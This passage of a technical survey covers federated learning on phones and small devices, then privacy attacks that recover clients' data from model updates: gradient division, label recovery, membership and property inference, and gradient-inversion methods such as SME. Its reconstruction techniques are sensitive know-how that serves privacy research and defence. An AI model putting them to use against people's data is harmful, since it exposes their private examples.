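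Other phones never enter these statistics. Bonawitz and colleagues pointed out that in some countries most people rarely have access to an unmetered network, and that their system required a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory. They relied on live tests of the finished model to detect any harm and had found none by 2019. But such tests can miss a problem that affects a minority. In Meta's experiment, ignoring slow phones raised perplexity by only 7% overall but by 53% for people with the most data.

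In Google's newer system, phones upload encrypted examples and protected servers do the training. This system reached more phones. For the Japanese model, it gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Preparing an upload takes much less work than training, so interruptions were rare. The vast majority of available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data. The server can also schedule the uploads evenly. With the same number of rounds and cohort size, training uses each upload only about 1.1 times on average.

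Some bias remains because a phone must still be charging and on wi-fi at some point during the collection period. People whose phones seldom meet those conditions are less likely to influence the model.

### How large a model a phone can train

In 2024, Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for training on phones at about 10 to 20 million parameters. By then, the main bottleneck for large models was the phone's memory and processing power, followed by communication. Adapters such as LoRA could raise the limit, but not to billions of parameters.

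Training on a server removes this limit in principle, but so far Google has used the new system only for models of up to 10 million parameters. Much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment.

Uploading the examples can also take less bandwidth than uploading an update. In the 2019 keyboard run, each person supplied about 400 sentences on average. At 50 bytes per sentence, that is 20 kB of text, while an uncompressed update for 1.4 million parameters is 5.6 MB. Bonawitz and colleagues had already noted that updates could be larger than the raw data, and saw the extra traffic as a possible tradeoff for better privacy.

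### Memory on small devices

Sensors, meters and other connected devices, together called the Internet of Things, have much tighter limits than phones. Many run on a microcontroller, a simple chip with tens to hundreds of kilobytes of working memory. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of the STM32L475, which has 128 KB.

Training has to fit the model's parameters, each layer's intermediate results and the gradients into the device's memory. At 4 bytes per number, 128 KB holds 32,768 numbers, so parameters and gradients alone limit the model to about 16,000 parameters. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) describes one workaround, which is to train only the final layer. *Tin-Tin* (2025) replaces 4-byte numbers with 1-byte integers, and estimates that some very simple models could then train on chips with as little as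 2 KB of memory.

### Slow and unreliable radio links

Remote sensors often use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio technology. Singh and Borkotoky (2025), in *Federated Learning Over LoRa Networks*, give its limits as 300 to 27,000 bits per second and 51 to 222 bytes per message. In the European band they consider, a device may transmit only 1% of the time.

In *Federated Learning for Remote IoT over LPWAN*, Bandaru, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated LoRa links for a model that detects faulty bridge sensors, using data from a bridge in China. Clients trained only the last layers of a large image network, but each update was still 8,420 kB. Sending one at LoRa's top speed would take 42 minutes, so under the 1% limit on transmission time, a device could send one every three days. At the lowest speed, it could send one every 260 days.

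The researchers kept only the largest 0.1% of the numbers in each update and compressed them to about 5 kB. Sending each update takes 1.5 seconds at the top speed and a little over two minutes at the lowest. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 85%.

Frames can also get lost. A 5 kB update fills 99 of the smallest frames, and if each has a 95% chance of arriving, all 99 arrive only 0.6% of the time. The usual remedy is erasure correction, in which the sender transmits, say, 198 frames that each combine parts of the update, and the receiver can reconstruct the update from any 99 of them. When Singh and Borkotoky simulated training on handwritten digits without erasure correction, accuracy was extremely poor.

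With erasure correction, the bridge model reached about 83% accuracy. But when Bandaru and colleagues chose the radio settings to suit only the client with the most data, accuracy levelled off at 68%. Each of the seven clients held examples of only one kind of sensor behaviour, so the model couldn't learn a category if the client holding it was out of radio range.

### When local training sends more data

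A client that takes part in $r$ rounds downloads and uploads a total of $2rdb$ bytes, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $b$ is the number of bytes per parameter. If its data is smaller than that, sending the data once requires less communication.

In *In-network Attack Detection with Federated Deep Learning in IoT Networks*, Chaudhary, Rajasegarar and colleagues (2026) built a network of nine Raspberry Pi computers with short-range Zigbee radios. Three of the computers trained a 12.6 KB model to recognise attacks on the network. The researchers report that federated training exchanged 378 KB in five hours, compared with 4.5 MB for sending the raw traffic logs to a central computer. On two of the three devices, detection was about as good as with central training, but on the third it was clearly worse.

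The saving is less certain than it looks. The 378 KB figure assumes one round per hour, but the paper describes the devices as sending updates every ten minutes, which would total about 2.3 MB. The model also doesn't need the raw logs, because its input is 31 numbers per minute. Sending those numbers from three devices for five hours would take about 112 KB at 4 bytes each, less than a third of the 378 KB.

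Federated training is more likely to save traffic when devices record video, sound or vibration, because these recordings contain far more data than a small model.

### Energy

The size of the update largely determines whether communication or computation uses more of a device's energy. *Energy-Efficient Federated Learning with Relay-Assisted Aggregation in IIoT Networks* (2025) found that in a simulated factory, communication took 5% to 10% of a sensor's energy when messages were 10 kilobits, enough for about 300 uncompressed parameters. When messages were several megabits, communication could take as much energy as computation, or far more.

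Training may also be a small part of the computation. *Federated Few-Shot Learning on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) tested physical devices with chips that imitate the way neurons signal. Each device sent 4.8 to 19.2 kB per exchange. Learning on the chip used about 0.75 millijoules, but an ordinary processor first had to convert the raw data into features, which used about 500 millijoules per 100 samples. A more efficient training method would therefore hardly change the total energy use.

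The largest reported saving comes from sensors on German railway tracks. In *Towards Energy Impact on AI-Powered 6G IoT Networks*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared central and federated training of a model that predicts train speeds. The two methods reached similar accuracy after 20 rounds. For 208 sensors in Kassel, they put the energy use at 144.6 kWh for central training and 41.7 kWh for federated training. The sensors sent their readings to nearby computers, which did the training.

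These figures are weak evidence that federated training itself saves energy. Federated training used more energy for transmission than central training did, and transmission made up as much as 70% of its total, so the whole saving came from computation. But the federated version ran on low-power boards and the central version on a powerful desktop computer, so training centrally on an equally efficient machine might have saved just as much. Software estimated the energy use of both versions. The results for all four cities also work out at 0.70 kWh per sensor for central training and 0.20 for federated training, which suggests that the researchers scaled up one measurement.

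## What a single update gives away directly

A client computes its update from its own data, and in some models the server can undo part of that computation with ordinary arithmetic. The simplest case is a bag-of-words model, which McMahan and colleagues warned about. Its input lists how many times each vocabulary word occurs in a text.

Suppose the vocabulary is "later", "see", "tomorrow" and "you", and someone types "see you tomorrow". The input is the list of word counts, (0, 1, 1, 1). The gradient for each word's weight is its count times an error signal, which measures how the loss responds to the model's output. If the error signal is −0.5, the gradient is (0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and the zero shows that the person did not type "later". If the client sums the gradients of many messages, a word that appears in none of them still has a gradient of zero. Extra local steps don't hide this,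 because plain SGD never changes a weight whose gradient is always zero. The update reveals which words the person typed, but not their order.

*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that neural networks for text have the same weakness. These networks begin with an embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers per word, and a training step changes only the rows for words in the batch.

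### What the information bound guarantees

McMahan and colleagues also argued that updates "never contain more information than the raw training data". This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $S$ be some secret about the client's owner, such as an illness, $D$ the client's data and $U$ its update. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The client computes $U$ from $D$, so as long as nothing else in the computation depends on $S$,

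$$I(S;U) \le I(S;D)$$

The argument is correct, but it shows only that an update can't reveal more than the client's data contains. A client that uploaded a copy of its data would satisfy the inequality too.

An update can also be large enough to hold all of a client's data. In the MNIST experiments, each client held 600 images of 784 pixels, or about 3.8 million bits at 8 bits per pixel. An update for the convolutional network has 1,663,370 numbers of 32 bits each, or about 53 million bits, which is about 14 times as many. McMahan and colleagues also wrote that updates will generally contain much less information than the data. That may often be true, but it depends on the model and the client, and the data processing inequality doesn't prove it.

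### Recovering an input by division

In a fully connected layer, every unit takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and adds a number called a bias. If the first layer of a network has this form, unit $i$ computes $z_i = W_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $x$ is the client's example, $W_i$ the unit's row of weights and $b_i$ its bias. Let $\delta_i$ be the unit's error signal, the rate at which the loss changes with $z_i$. By the chain rule,

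$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_i} = \delta_i\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i$$

Dividing any one unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives $x$ exactly, provided the unit's error signal isn't zero. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) notes that with the common ReLU function, which outputs zero whenever $z_i$ is negative, the example has to activate the unit.

For a client with one example, the division still works after any number of local steps of plain SGD. The input $x$ is the same at every step, so each step changes the weights by exactly $x$ times the change in the bias, and the totals have the same ratio:

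$$\frac{\Delta W_i}{\Delta b_i} = \frac{-\eta\,(\delta_i^{(1)} + \delta_i^{(2)} + \cdots)\,x}{-\eta\,(\delta_i^{(1)} + \delta_i^{(2)} + \cdots)} = x$$

Suppose $x = (2, 5)$, the learning rate is 0.1, and the unit's error signal is −0.3 at the first step and −0.1 at the second. The bias rises by 0.03 and then by 0.01, for a total of 0.04. The weights rise by (0.06, 0.15) and then by (0.02, 0.05), for a total of (0.08, 0.20). Dividing the weights' total by the bias's total gives (2, 5), which is $x$. The server doesn't need to know the learning rate or the number of steps. The division would also recover $x$ if the client used momentum, but not if it used Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately.

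Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that a single gradient reveals the input to a fully connected layer anywhere in a network. In the first layer, that input is the data itself. In later layers, it is the features computed by earlier layers. These features change during local training, so after several steps, dividing the layer's weight update by its bias update no longer recovers them exactly.

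The smaller of McMahan and colleagues' two MNIST networks is fully connected throughout, so the server could recover every pixel if a client held only one digit. Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, and for them the division yields features from near the end of the network instead. Clients also usually have more than one example.

### Several examples at once

With several examples, the ratio for unit $i$ is a weighted mixture of them:

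$$\frac{\Delta W_i}{\Delta b_i} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is example $j$'s share of the unit's total error signal. Bouros and Liavas (2026) derive this for a single gradient in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*. In the first layer, the same algebra also applies to several local steps, with the error signals summed over the steps.

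Suppose the client also holds the example (4, 1). If a unit's error signals for the two examples are in the ratio 3 to 1, the server gets $0.75 \times (2, 5) + 0.25 \times (4, 1) = (2.5, 4)$. If the signals have opposite signs, in the ratio 3 to −1, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5 and the result is (1, 7), which is close to neither example. But the server still recovers (2, 5) exactly from a unit that responds only to the first example. According to *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (2021), this exposes a few individual examples even in larger minibatches, though the attack succeeds less often as minibatches grow.

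The mixtures can be useful to the server even when no unit isolates an example. Bouros and Liavas point out that if the layer is wide enough, the number of linearly independent rows in its weight gradient normally equals the number of examples, so the server can usually work out the batch size.

*SPEAR* (2024) goes further and separates the examples exactly. The weight gradient is the table of error signals multiplied by the table of inputs, and it can be split into two such factors in endless ways. But in a ReLU network, about half of the true error signals are zero, and a wrong split almost never produces so many zeros. *SPEAR* searches for the split with these zeros, and *SPEAR++* (2025) extends the method to larger batches. Bouros and Liavas note that both methods depend on these zeros and on favourable layer sizes.

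Both methods also start from a single gradient. A FedAvg client with 600 images and a first layer of 200 units gives the server at most 200 mixtures of 600 unknown images, which is too few to recover the images by linear algebra. An attacker instead has to search for plausible images that would have produced the update.

### Recovering labels

The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient for a class's score is its predicted probability minus 1 if the class is right, and minus 0 if it is wrong. Each score includes a bias, so the bias has the same gradient. Averaged over a batch, the gradient for class $c$ is

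$$g_c = \bar{p}_c - s_c$$

where $\bar{p}_c$ is the mean predicted probability of the class and $s_c$ is its share of the batch. If the model gives a class a mean probability of 0.1 and the gradient is −0.2, the share must be $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$, or 15 examples in a batch of 50. With a single example the server needs only the signs, because the right class is the only one with a negative gradient.

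The server receives $g_c$ but not $\bar{p}_c$, which depends on the client's inputs. It can usually estimate $\bar{p}_c$ well. An untrained model with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, and later in training the server can run public examples through the model to get an estimate.

How much this matters depends on the labels. In a hospital they may be diagnoses, while in a next-word model they are the words the owner typed, so the shares would be that person's word frequencies.

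After several local steps, the server sees only the total change in the bias, and the class's average share over $u$ steps is

$$\bar{s}_c = \text{average of } \bar{p}_c \text{ over the steps} + \frac{\Delta b_c}{\eta u}$$

The predicted probabilities change as the client trains, and the server doesn't receive the intermediate models. Suppose a client takes four steps, each on its whole dataset, so the class's share stays at 0.3 while its mean predicted probability rises from 0.10 to 0.16, 0.20 and 0.24. The gradients average −0.125. A server that assumed a probability of 0.10 throughout would estimate the share at 0.225. If the returned model gives a probability of 0.26, the server can average 0.10 and 0.26 to get 0.18, and estimate the share at 0.305.

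*Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) tested both approaches on clients that each started with an untrained network and trained it on 50 handwritten characters. One approach, from *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021), uses only the starting model. The other interpolates between the starting and returned models. The table shows the average number of wrong labels out of 50.

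| Local steps | Starting model only | Starting and returned models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 50 (5 epochs) | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| 500 | 15.4 | 14.0 |

Interpolation works well up to about 100 steps. Even after 500 steps, it gets 36 of the 50 labels right, though there are 62 possible classes.

Chen and Vikalo (2024), in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*, simulated how the probabilities change during local training. On untrained models, they recovered at least 99.6% of labels after one local epoch and at least 90% after ten. Label recovery fell to about 80% once the model was 80% accurate, because an accurate model has small gradients, so errors in the estimates matter more.

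*Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024) objects that Chen and Vikalo's method assumes the client uses the same batch at every iteration. The objection applies to ordinary FedAvg clients, which work through different minibatches. The paper concludes that label recovery has not worked well with several local epochs and somewhat larger batches.

Averaging over clients also hides labels. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tried to recover them from the average of one FedAvg round. The attack found seven of eight labels when there was only one client, but did worse than a uniform guess when there were more than five. In plain FedAvg, however, the server also has each client's separate update.

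### Undoing local steps

Hidden intermediate models are no obstacle if the server can calculate them. Client A in the earlier hand-worked round had one example $y$ and the loss $(w - y)^2/2$. It received $w = 1$, took two steps at a learning rate of 0.5, and returned 1.75. Each step halves the distance to $y$, so two steps leave a quarter of it:

$$1.75 - y = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - y), \qquad y = \frac{4 \times 1.75 - 1}{3} = 2$$

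The server has every value in this equation except $y$, so it can recover the client's example exactly. More local steps would make recovery easier, because after ten steps the client would return 1.999, which is almost $y$.

If the client had several examples, the server would learn only their mean. For instance, the examples 1 and 3 produce the same update as 2 and 2. In a neural network, the effect of each step depends on the data in a more complicated way, and in general no such formula exists.

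### Testing whether a record was in the data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether a client trained on it. If the clients are training on patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

In a test by Melis and colleagues, two participants trained a model to predict the scores of health-care reviews on Yelp. Each had half the data and shared the gradient of one minibatch in each of 3,000 iterations. One participant acted as the attacker and saw what a server would see from a single client. The attacker used the embedding layer to list the words in each of the other participant's batches, and judged a review to be in the data if at least one batch contained all of its words.

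This test never misses a review that was in the data, but it can raise false alarms. With batches of 32 reviews, 92% of the reviews it flagged were in the data, but with batches of 512 only 62% were. Large batches contain so many words that other reviews match by chance. A FedAvg client reveals only the combined vocabulary of all its local steps, so the test should raise more false alarms there too.

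Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent results in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*. Their clients fine-tune a language model by training small added layers, and the attack relies on a layer's weight gradient being a mixture of that layer's inputs. To test whether a client trained on a particular text, the server runs the text through the model to find the input it produces at the added layer. If the client trained on the text, the server can rebuild that input almost exactly from the rows of the gradient. Otherwise, part of the input usually can't be rebuilt.

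AUC measures the attack's success as the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With batches of 16 texts and four models of up to 14 billion parameters, the AUC was 1.0 on two datasets of short texts, 0.88 to 0.94 on short Yelp tips, and 0.73 to 0.87 on film reviews. No earlier method exceeded 0.75 in the same tests. The attack is weaker on long texts because they add more inputs to the mixture, and with enough inputs almost any text fits. When clients trained LoRA adapters, the attack on the largest model still reached an AUC of 0.96 on one of the short-text datasets with batches of 1,024.

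These figures are for FedSGD. Several local steps would mix the texts of many batches into one update, which should weaken the attack. The attacker must also have the exact text, so they can use the attack to confirm a suspicion but not to read someone's messages.

### Inferring traits of the data

In property inference, an attacker tries to find out something about the data that the model isn't meant to learn. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) considers this a minor risk in general, because it reveals a fact about a whole dataset rather than a particular person. But the paper makes an exception for federated learning, because a client may be a phone that holds its owner's health measurements, and a property of that dataset is a property of the owner.

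Melis and colleagues had two participants train a network to recognise gender from photographs of faces. One of them, the attacker, wanted to know which of the other's batches showed people wearing sunglasses. It had its own photos with and without sunglasses. During training it computed gradients on both kinds, trained a second classifier to tell the two sets of gradients apart, and applied the classifier to the gradients it received.

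The AUC was 0.94 for eyeglasses and 1.0 for sunglasses, even though wearing sunglasses was almost uncorrelated with gender in the data. Melis and colleagues found that the network's early layers had learned to separate faces by traits unrelated to its task. However, the experiment favoured the attacker because half of the target's batches contained only people with the trait and the others contained none.

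The attack was less reliable under FedAvg, where each participant trained on ten batches before averaging. The attacker was a participant who saw only the average and tried to detect whether another participant's photos mostly showed a particular person. The attack succeeded for two people and failed for two others. It would have been easier for a server that saw each update separately.

In *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025), the server is the attacker. Each simulated client fine-tuned a speech-recognition model on one recording and returned the changed weights. The server fine-tuned copies of the same model on public recordings of speakers with known traits. It then computed simple statistics for each set of weights, such as the mean and spread of each block, and assigned the client to the group of speakers with the most similar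 statistics.

On three models, the attack distinguished speakers aged 18–24 from those aged 35–44 with 94% to 100% accuracy, and native from non-native English speakers with 80% to 100% accuracy. Its accuracy for gender was only 46% to 64%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although gender is easy to hear in a voice. The tests were small, with 70 speakers for age and 50 test speakers for accent, all reading the same sentence. The traits would probably be harder to isolate in ordinary speech.

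Al-Ali and colleagues think the difference arises because the models had already learned from many male and female voices but from few accents, so an unfamiliar accent causes a larger and more distinctive change in the weights. To check this, they trained one model on 137 extra recordings in ten accents before repeating the attack. The attack's accuracy on those accents fell from at least 90% to at most 20%, where guessing would give 10%. It still identified speakers of five other accents, such as Japanese and Polish, with few errors.

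## Reconstructing training data from averaged local steps

When no formula recovers a client's examples, the server can search for them using gradient inversion. It starts with a random guess at the data, computes the gradient that guess would produce, and compares it with the gradient it received. It then adjusts the guess to bring the two gradients closer, repeating until they match.

### Matching a single gradient

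Suppose a model with one parameter $w$ predicts $wx$ from the input $x$. If the right answer is $y$ and the loss is $(wx-y)^2/2$, the gradient is $(wx-y)x$. The server sent $w = 1$, knows that $y = 3$, and received a gradient of −2, so it can search for an $x$ that gives the same gradient. A guess of 2.5 gives −1.25. Moving the guess to 2.2 gives −1.76, and the search settles at 2, where the gradient is −2. A search that starts at 0.5 settles at 1 instead, because that input also gives −2. A real gradient has one number per parameter, which rules out most wrong guesses but not necessarily all of them.

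Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the method for neural networks in general. Their attack guesses both an input $\tilde{x}$ and a label $\tilde{y}$, and minimises the squared Euclidean distance to the observed gradient $g$:

$$\min_{\tilde{x},\,\tilde{y}}\ \lVert \nabla \ell(w; \tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) - g \rVert^2$$

The search reverses training by keeping the parameters fixed and changing the pixels. It differentiates an expression that already contains a gradient, so the loss must have second derivatives. Zhu, Liu and Han therefore replaced the usual ReLU function in their image network with a smooth one.

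The attack recovered nearly exact copies of single images, including photographs of faces. For text, it searched for the words' embedding vectors and looked up the nearest word to each. In a test on three sentences from a conference website, it started from random words and came close to the original text within 30 iterations.

Batches were harder to reconstruct because the order of the images makes no difference to the gradient. Eight images have 40,320 equally good orderings, and a search that adjusted all the images at once converged too slowly. Adjusting one image at a time solved this for small batches. All these tests used untrained networks with random parameters.

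The search also didn't reliably converge or find the right label. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) addressed this by reading the label directly from the gradient, as the last section described, and searching only for the input. Most later attacks also work out the labels first.

### Matching the direction instead

Geiping and colleagues argued that Euclidean distance is the wrong measure for realistic networks. The length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits an example, and it shrinks as training proceeds. The direction contains more information about the example itself. Their objective therefore compares only directions, using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

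$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\ 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla \ell(w; \tilde{x}, y),\, g \rangle}{\lVert \nabla \ell(w; \tilde{x}, y) \rVert\, \lVert g \rVert} + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(\tilde{x})$$

The first two terms sum to zero when the gradients point in the same direction. The total variation, $\mathrm{TV}$, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises noisy images more than smooth ones. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight.

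Papers on these attacks usually measure success by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\mathrm{MSE}$ is the mean squared error per pixel,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

in decibels (dB). At 20 dB the typical error is 10% of the brightness range, and every further 6 dB halves it. On the small images in these tests, the main features become hard to recognise below about 18 dB.

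On the small, smooth, untrained network from the 2019 work, the older attack did far better than the new one, reaching 46.3 dB against 18.0. On a trained ResNet, a standard deep image network, the older attack reached only 6.9 dB and the new one 14.0. In a separate test on a trained ResNet-18, going back to Euclidean distance lowered reconstruction quality by 5 dB, while dropping the smoothness term lowered it by only 0.2. The new attack also recovered recognisable photographs from a trained 152-layer network, given the gradient of one photograph at a time. Its success depended heavily on the photograph. It reconstructed two photographs of fish clearly, but recovered almost nothing from one of a black swan.

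Geiping and colleagues also ran some of the first tests on FedAvg, using an untrained network with eight convolutional layers. When the client had one image, 100 local steps did not noticeably reduce the quality of the reconstruction. The attack failed only at a learning rate so high that training would have diverged. The table shows the average PSNR on CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Images on the client | Epochs | Minibatch size | Local steps | PSNR (dB) |
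|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 16.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 16.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 16.6 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14.7 |

Images were no harder to reconstruct after five epochs of local training than after one. Training on several images made reconstruction much harder, and splitting them into minibatches made it harder still. Some images still leak far more than the average suggests. From a single gradient averaged over 100 photographs, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed the object.

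### Why a FedAvg update is harder to invert

In a FedAvg round, the server receives the sum of many gradients, and the client computed all but the first at models the server never saw. Suppose the client in the one-parameter example takes two local steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Its model goes from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.32. Dividing the total change by the learning rate and the number of steps gives an average gradient of −1.6. If the server treats this as the gradient at the starting model, it solves $(x-3)x = -1.6$ and gets $x = 2.31$ instead of 2. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) notes that this bias grows with the number of local steps.

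The server also doesn't know which examples the client used in which step. There are about $5 \times 10^{43}$ ways to divide 50 images into ten successive minibatches of five, and the client normally chooses a new division for every epoch.

Labels are also harder to recover, as the last section described, because both the model and the labels in the minibatch change at every step.

### Simulating the client's training

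Dimitrov and colleagues recreate the hidden models. Their attack starts from the model the server sent and simulates the client's whole local training on guessed images. It then measures the cosine distance between the simulated update and the real one, computes how each guessed pixel affected the result, and adjusts the pixels. In the one-parameter example, simulating both steps with a guess of 2.31 gives a final model of about 1.23 instead of the real 1.32, which a guess of 2 reproduces exactly.

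For the unknown minibatches, the attack picks one random division and uses it in every epoch. This crude choice works because most divisions lead to similar models by the end of an epoch. The attack makes a separate guess at the images for each epoch, so a client with 50 images and ten epochs requires 500 guessed images. That gives the search a lot of freedom, but the attacker knows that every epoch used the same 50 images. The attack therefore adds a penalty when the epochs disagree:

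$$\frac{1}{E^2}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{e'=1}^{E} \left\lVert a(\tilde{X}_e) - a(\tilde{X}_{e'}) \right\rVert$$

Here $\tilde{X}_e$ is the set of images guessed for epoch $e$, and $a$ is a summary that doesn't depend on the order of the images. For handwriting, the average image was the best summary. At the end, the program matches the versions of each image across epochs and averages them, which removes much of the noise.

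The labels come from the interpolation method in the last section.

The tests used 100 clients with 50 images each, from either FEMNIST (handwritten characters grouped by writer) or CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 categories). The networks were untrained and had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The attacker knew the learning rate, the minibatch size, and the number of images and epochs. An image counted as recovered if its PSNR was above 20 dB on FEMNIST or 19 dB on CIFAR-100. In the table, the one-step attack treats the update as a single gradient computed at the starting model, and both attacks use the same estimated labels.

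| Epochs | Minibatch size | Local steps | FEMNIST, simulation | FEMNIST, one-step | CIFAR-100, simulation | CIFAR-100, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 37.2% | 35.7% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 51.9% | 12.5% | 46.7% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 48.5% | 7.2% | 46.0% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1 | 500 | 21.4% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% |

Local training nearly defeats the one-step attack, but the simulation recovers almost half the images after 100 steps. It does better after five epochs than after one, and the difference is very large on photographs. Dimitrov and colleagues think this is because each image affects the update several times. Reshuffling the minibatches between epochs also helps the attacker slightly, perhaps because each image is grouped with different images each time and becomes easier to separate from them.

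The fall at 500 steps comes partly from errors in the estimated label counts. After 500 steps, the attack recovered 49.5% of the characters when it was given the true label counts, compared with 21.4% when it had to estimate them. Without the penalty, it recovered only 21.5% even with the true counts.

Knowing the exact training settings mattered less. Dimitrov and colleagues had clients train for five epochs and gave the attack the right number of steps but the wrong number of epochs. Given the true label counts, the attack still recovered 51% to 56% of the characters, compared with 63% when it had all the right settings.

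### Replacing the simulation with one model

Simulation takes a lot of computing resources because the program has to trace the effect of every pixel through every local step. Zhu, Yao and Blaschko (2023), in *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)*, estimated that attacking a CIFAR-100 client after 250 steps would take 102 GB of graphics memory, more than they had.

The paper's own method, SME, needs only one gradient per iteration. In the one-parameter example, the average gradient was −1.6. A model with $w = 1.1$ has exactly that gradient on the true input of 2, although the client's model was never at 1.1. If the server computes gradients at this surrogate model instead of the starting one, the true input's gradient matches the average.

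SME looks for the surrogate on the straight line between the model the server sent, $w_0$, and the model the client returned after $u$ steps, $w_u$:

$$\hat{w} = \alpha w_0 + (1-\alpha) w_u, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The attack adjusts $\alpha$ and the guessed images together until the gradient at $\hat{w}$ points in the same direction as $w_0 - w_u$. This wouldn't work with one parameter, because different values of $\alpha$ fit different inputs. But a network has many parameters, and $\alpha$ adds only one unknown.

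A suitable surrogate exists if the path of local training stays in a plane. If the path bends in only one direction, the gradient typically points to the left at one end of the straight line between the path's endpoints and to the right at the other. The gradient changes continuously in between, so it must point along the line somewhere. This can fail in three dimensions. For some spiral paths, the gradient is 45 degrees off the line's direction at every point on the line.

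In real local training, each client's gradients lay close to a single plane. Zhu, Yao and Blaschko trained clients with 50 handwritten characters in four settings and found the plane that best fitted each client's gradients. On average, even the worst-fitting gradient had at least 96% of its length in that plane. The cosine between the update and the gradient at the best surrogate (1 is a perfect match) was at least 0.97 in every setting.

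They compared SME with the simulation attack and with the 2020 objective applied to the update as if it were a single gradient. The figures are PSNR in dB for CIFAR-100 clients with 50 images and minibatches of 10.

| Local steps | Single gradient | Simulation | SME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.9 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| 250 | 12.1 | not enough memory | 18.3 |

On FEMNIST clients with 50 images, SME and the simulation were within 0.5 dB of each other. SME was much faster, taking 1.6 hours for a hundred attacks on CIFAR-100 clients that had trained for 100 steps, compared with 67.6 hours for the simulation. It also requires less knowledge. Apart from the labels, the attacker needs only the two models and the number of images, which clients normally report.

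The simulation usually matched the update more closely than SME did, even when the images it reconstructed were worse. Zhu, Yao and Blaschko suggest that different sets of images can take a model from the same starting weights to the same final weights, much as inputs of 1 and 2 both gave a gradient of −2. A close match therefore doesn't prove that the attacker has found the client's data.

### Using several points on the path

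The gradient at one model can only approximate an average of gradients at many, and the approximation gets worse as the path gets longer. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, let the surrogate move off the straight line, with a penalty for moving far. The current version of their attack also computes gradients at two models, one on each side of the surrogate, and averages them. On CIFAR-100 after 100 steps, moving off the line raised PSNR from 21.5 to 25.0 dB, and also using two models raised it to 26.1 dB. An attack took 25 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

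Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, take this further. Their method, PI-SME, treats the update as an integral of the gradient along the client's path. It models the path as a smooth curve with fixed ends and one adjustable control point $P$:

$$w(t) = (1-t)^2 w_0 + 2t(1-t)P + t^2 w_u, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The attack computes the gradient of the guessed images $\tilde{X}$, with their labels $Y$, at seven points $t_1, \dots, t_7$ on this curve and takes a weighted average:

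$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{7} c_i\, \nabla \ell(w(t_i); \tilde{X}, Y)$$

The points and the weights $c_i$ come from Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for estimating an integral accurately from a few values. The attack then adjusts the images and $P$ until $G$ points in the same direction as the update.

Ghosh and Bhattacharya tested the idea separately from the search by using a client's true images. They compared the update with the gradient at every model the client had passed through in 100 steps. Even the closest gradient differed from the update's direction by 0.024 (1 minus the cosine). Using two points on a fitted curve reduced this error to 0.008. Using more than three points had little effect on the error or on the quality of the recovered images.

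The table gives PSNR in dB for the full attacks. The 2020 method again treats the update as a single gradient, although Geiping and colleagues had matched the sum of the local gradients in their own FedAvg tests. The NL-SME row is for an earlier version of the method, which used a curve but computed the gradient at only one point.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, 250 steps | FEMNIST, 100 steps | FEMNIST, 250 steps |
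|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | 15.0 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| SME | 21.9 | 18.3 | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| NL-SME, earlier version | 25.8 | 20.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
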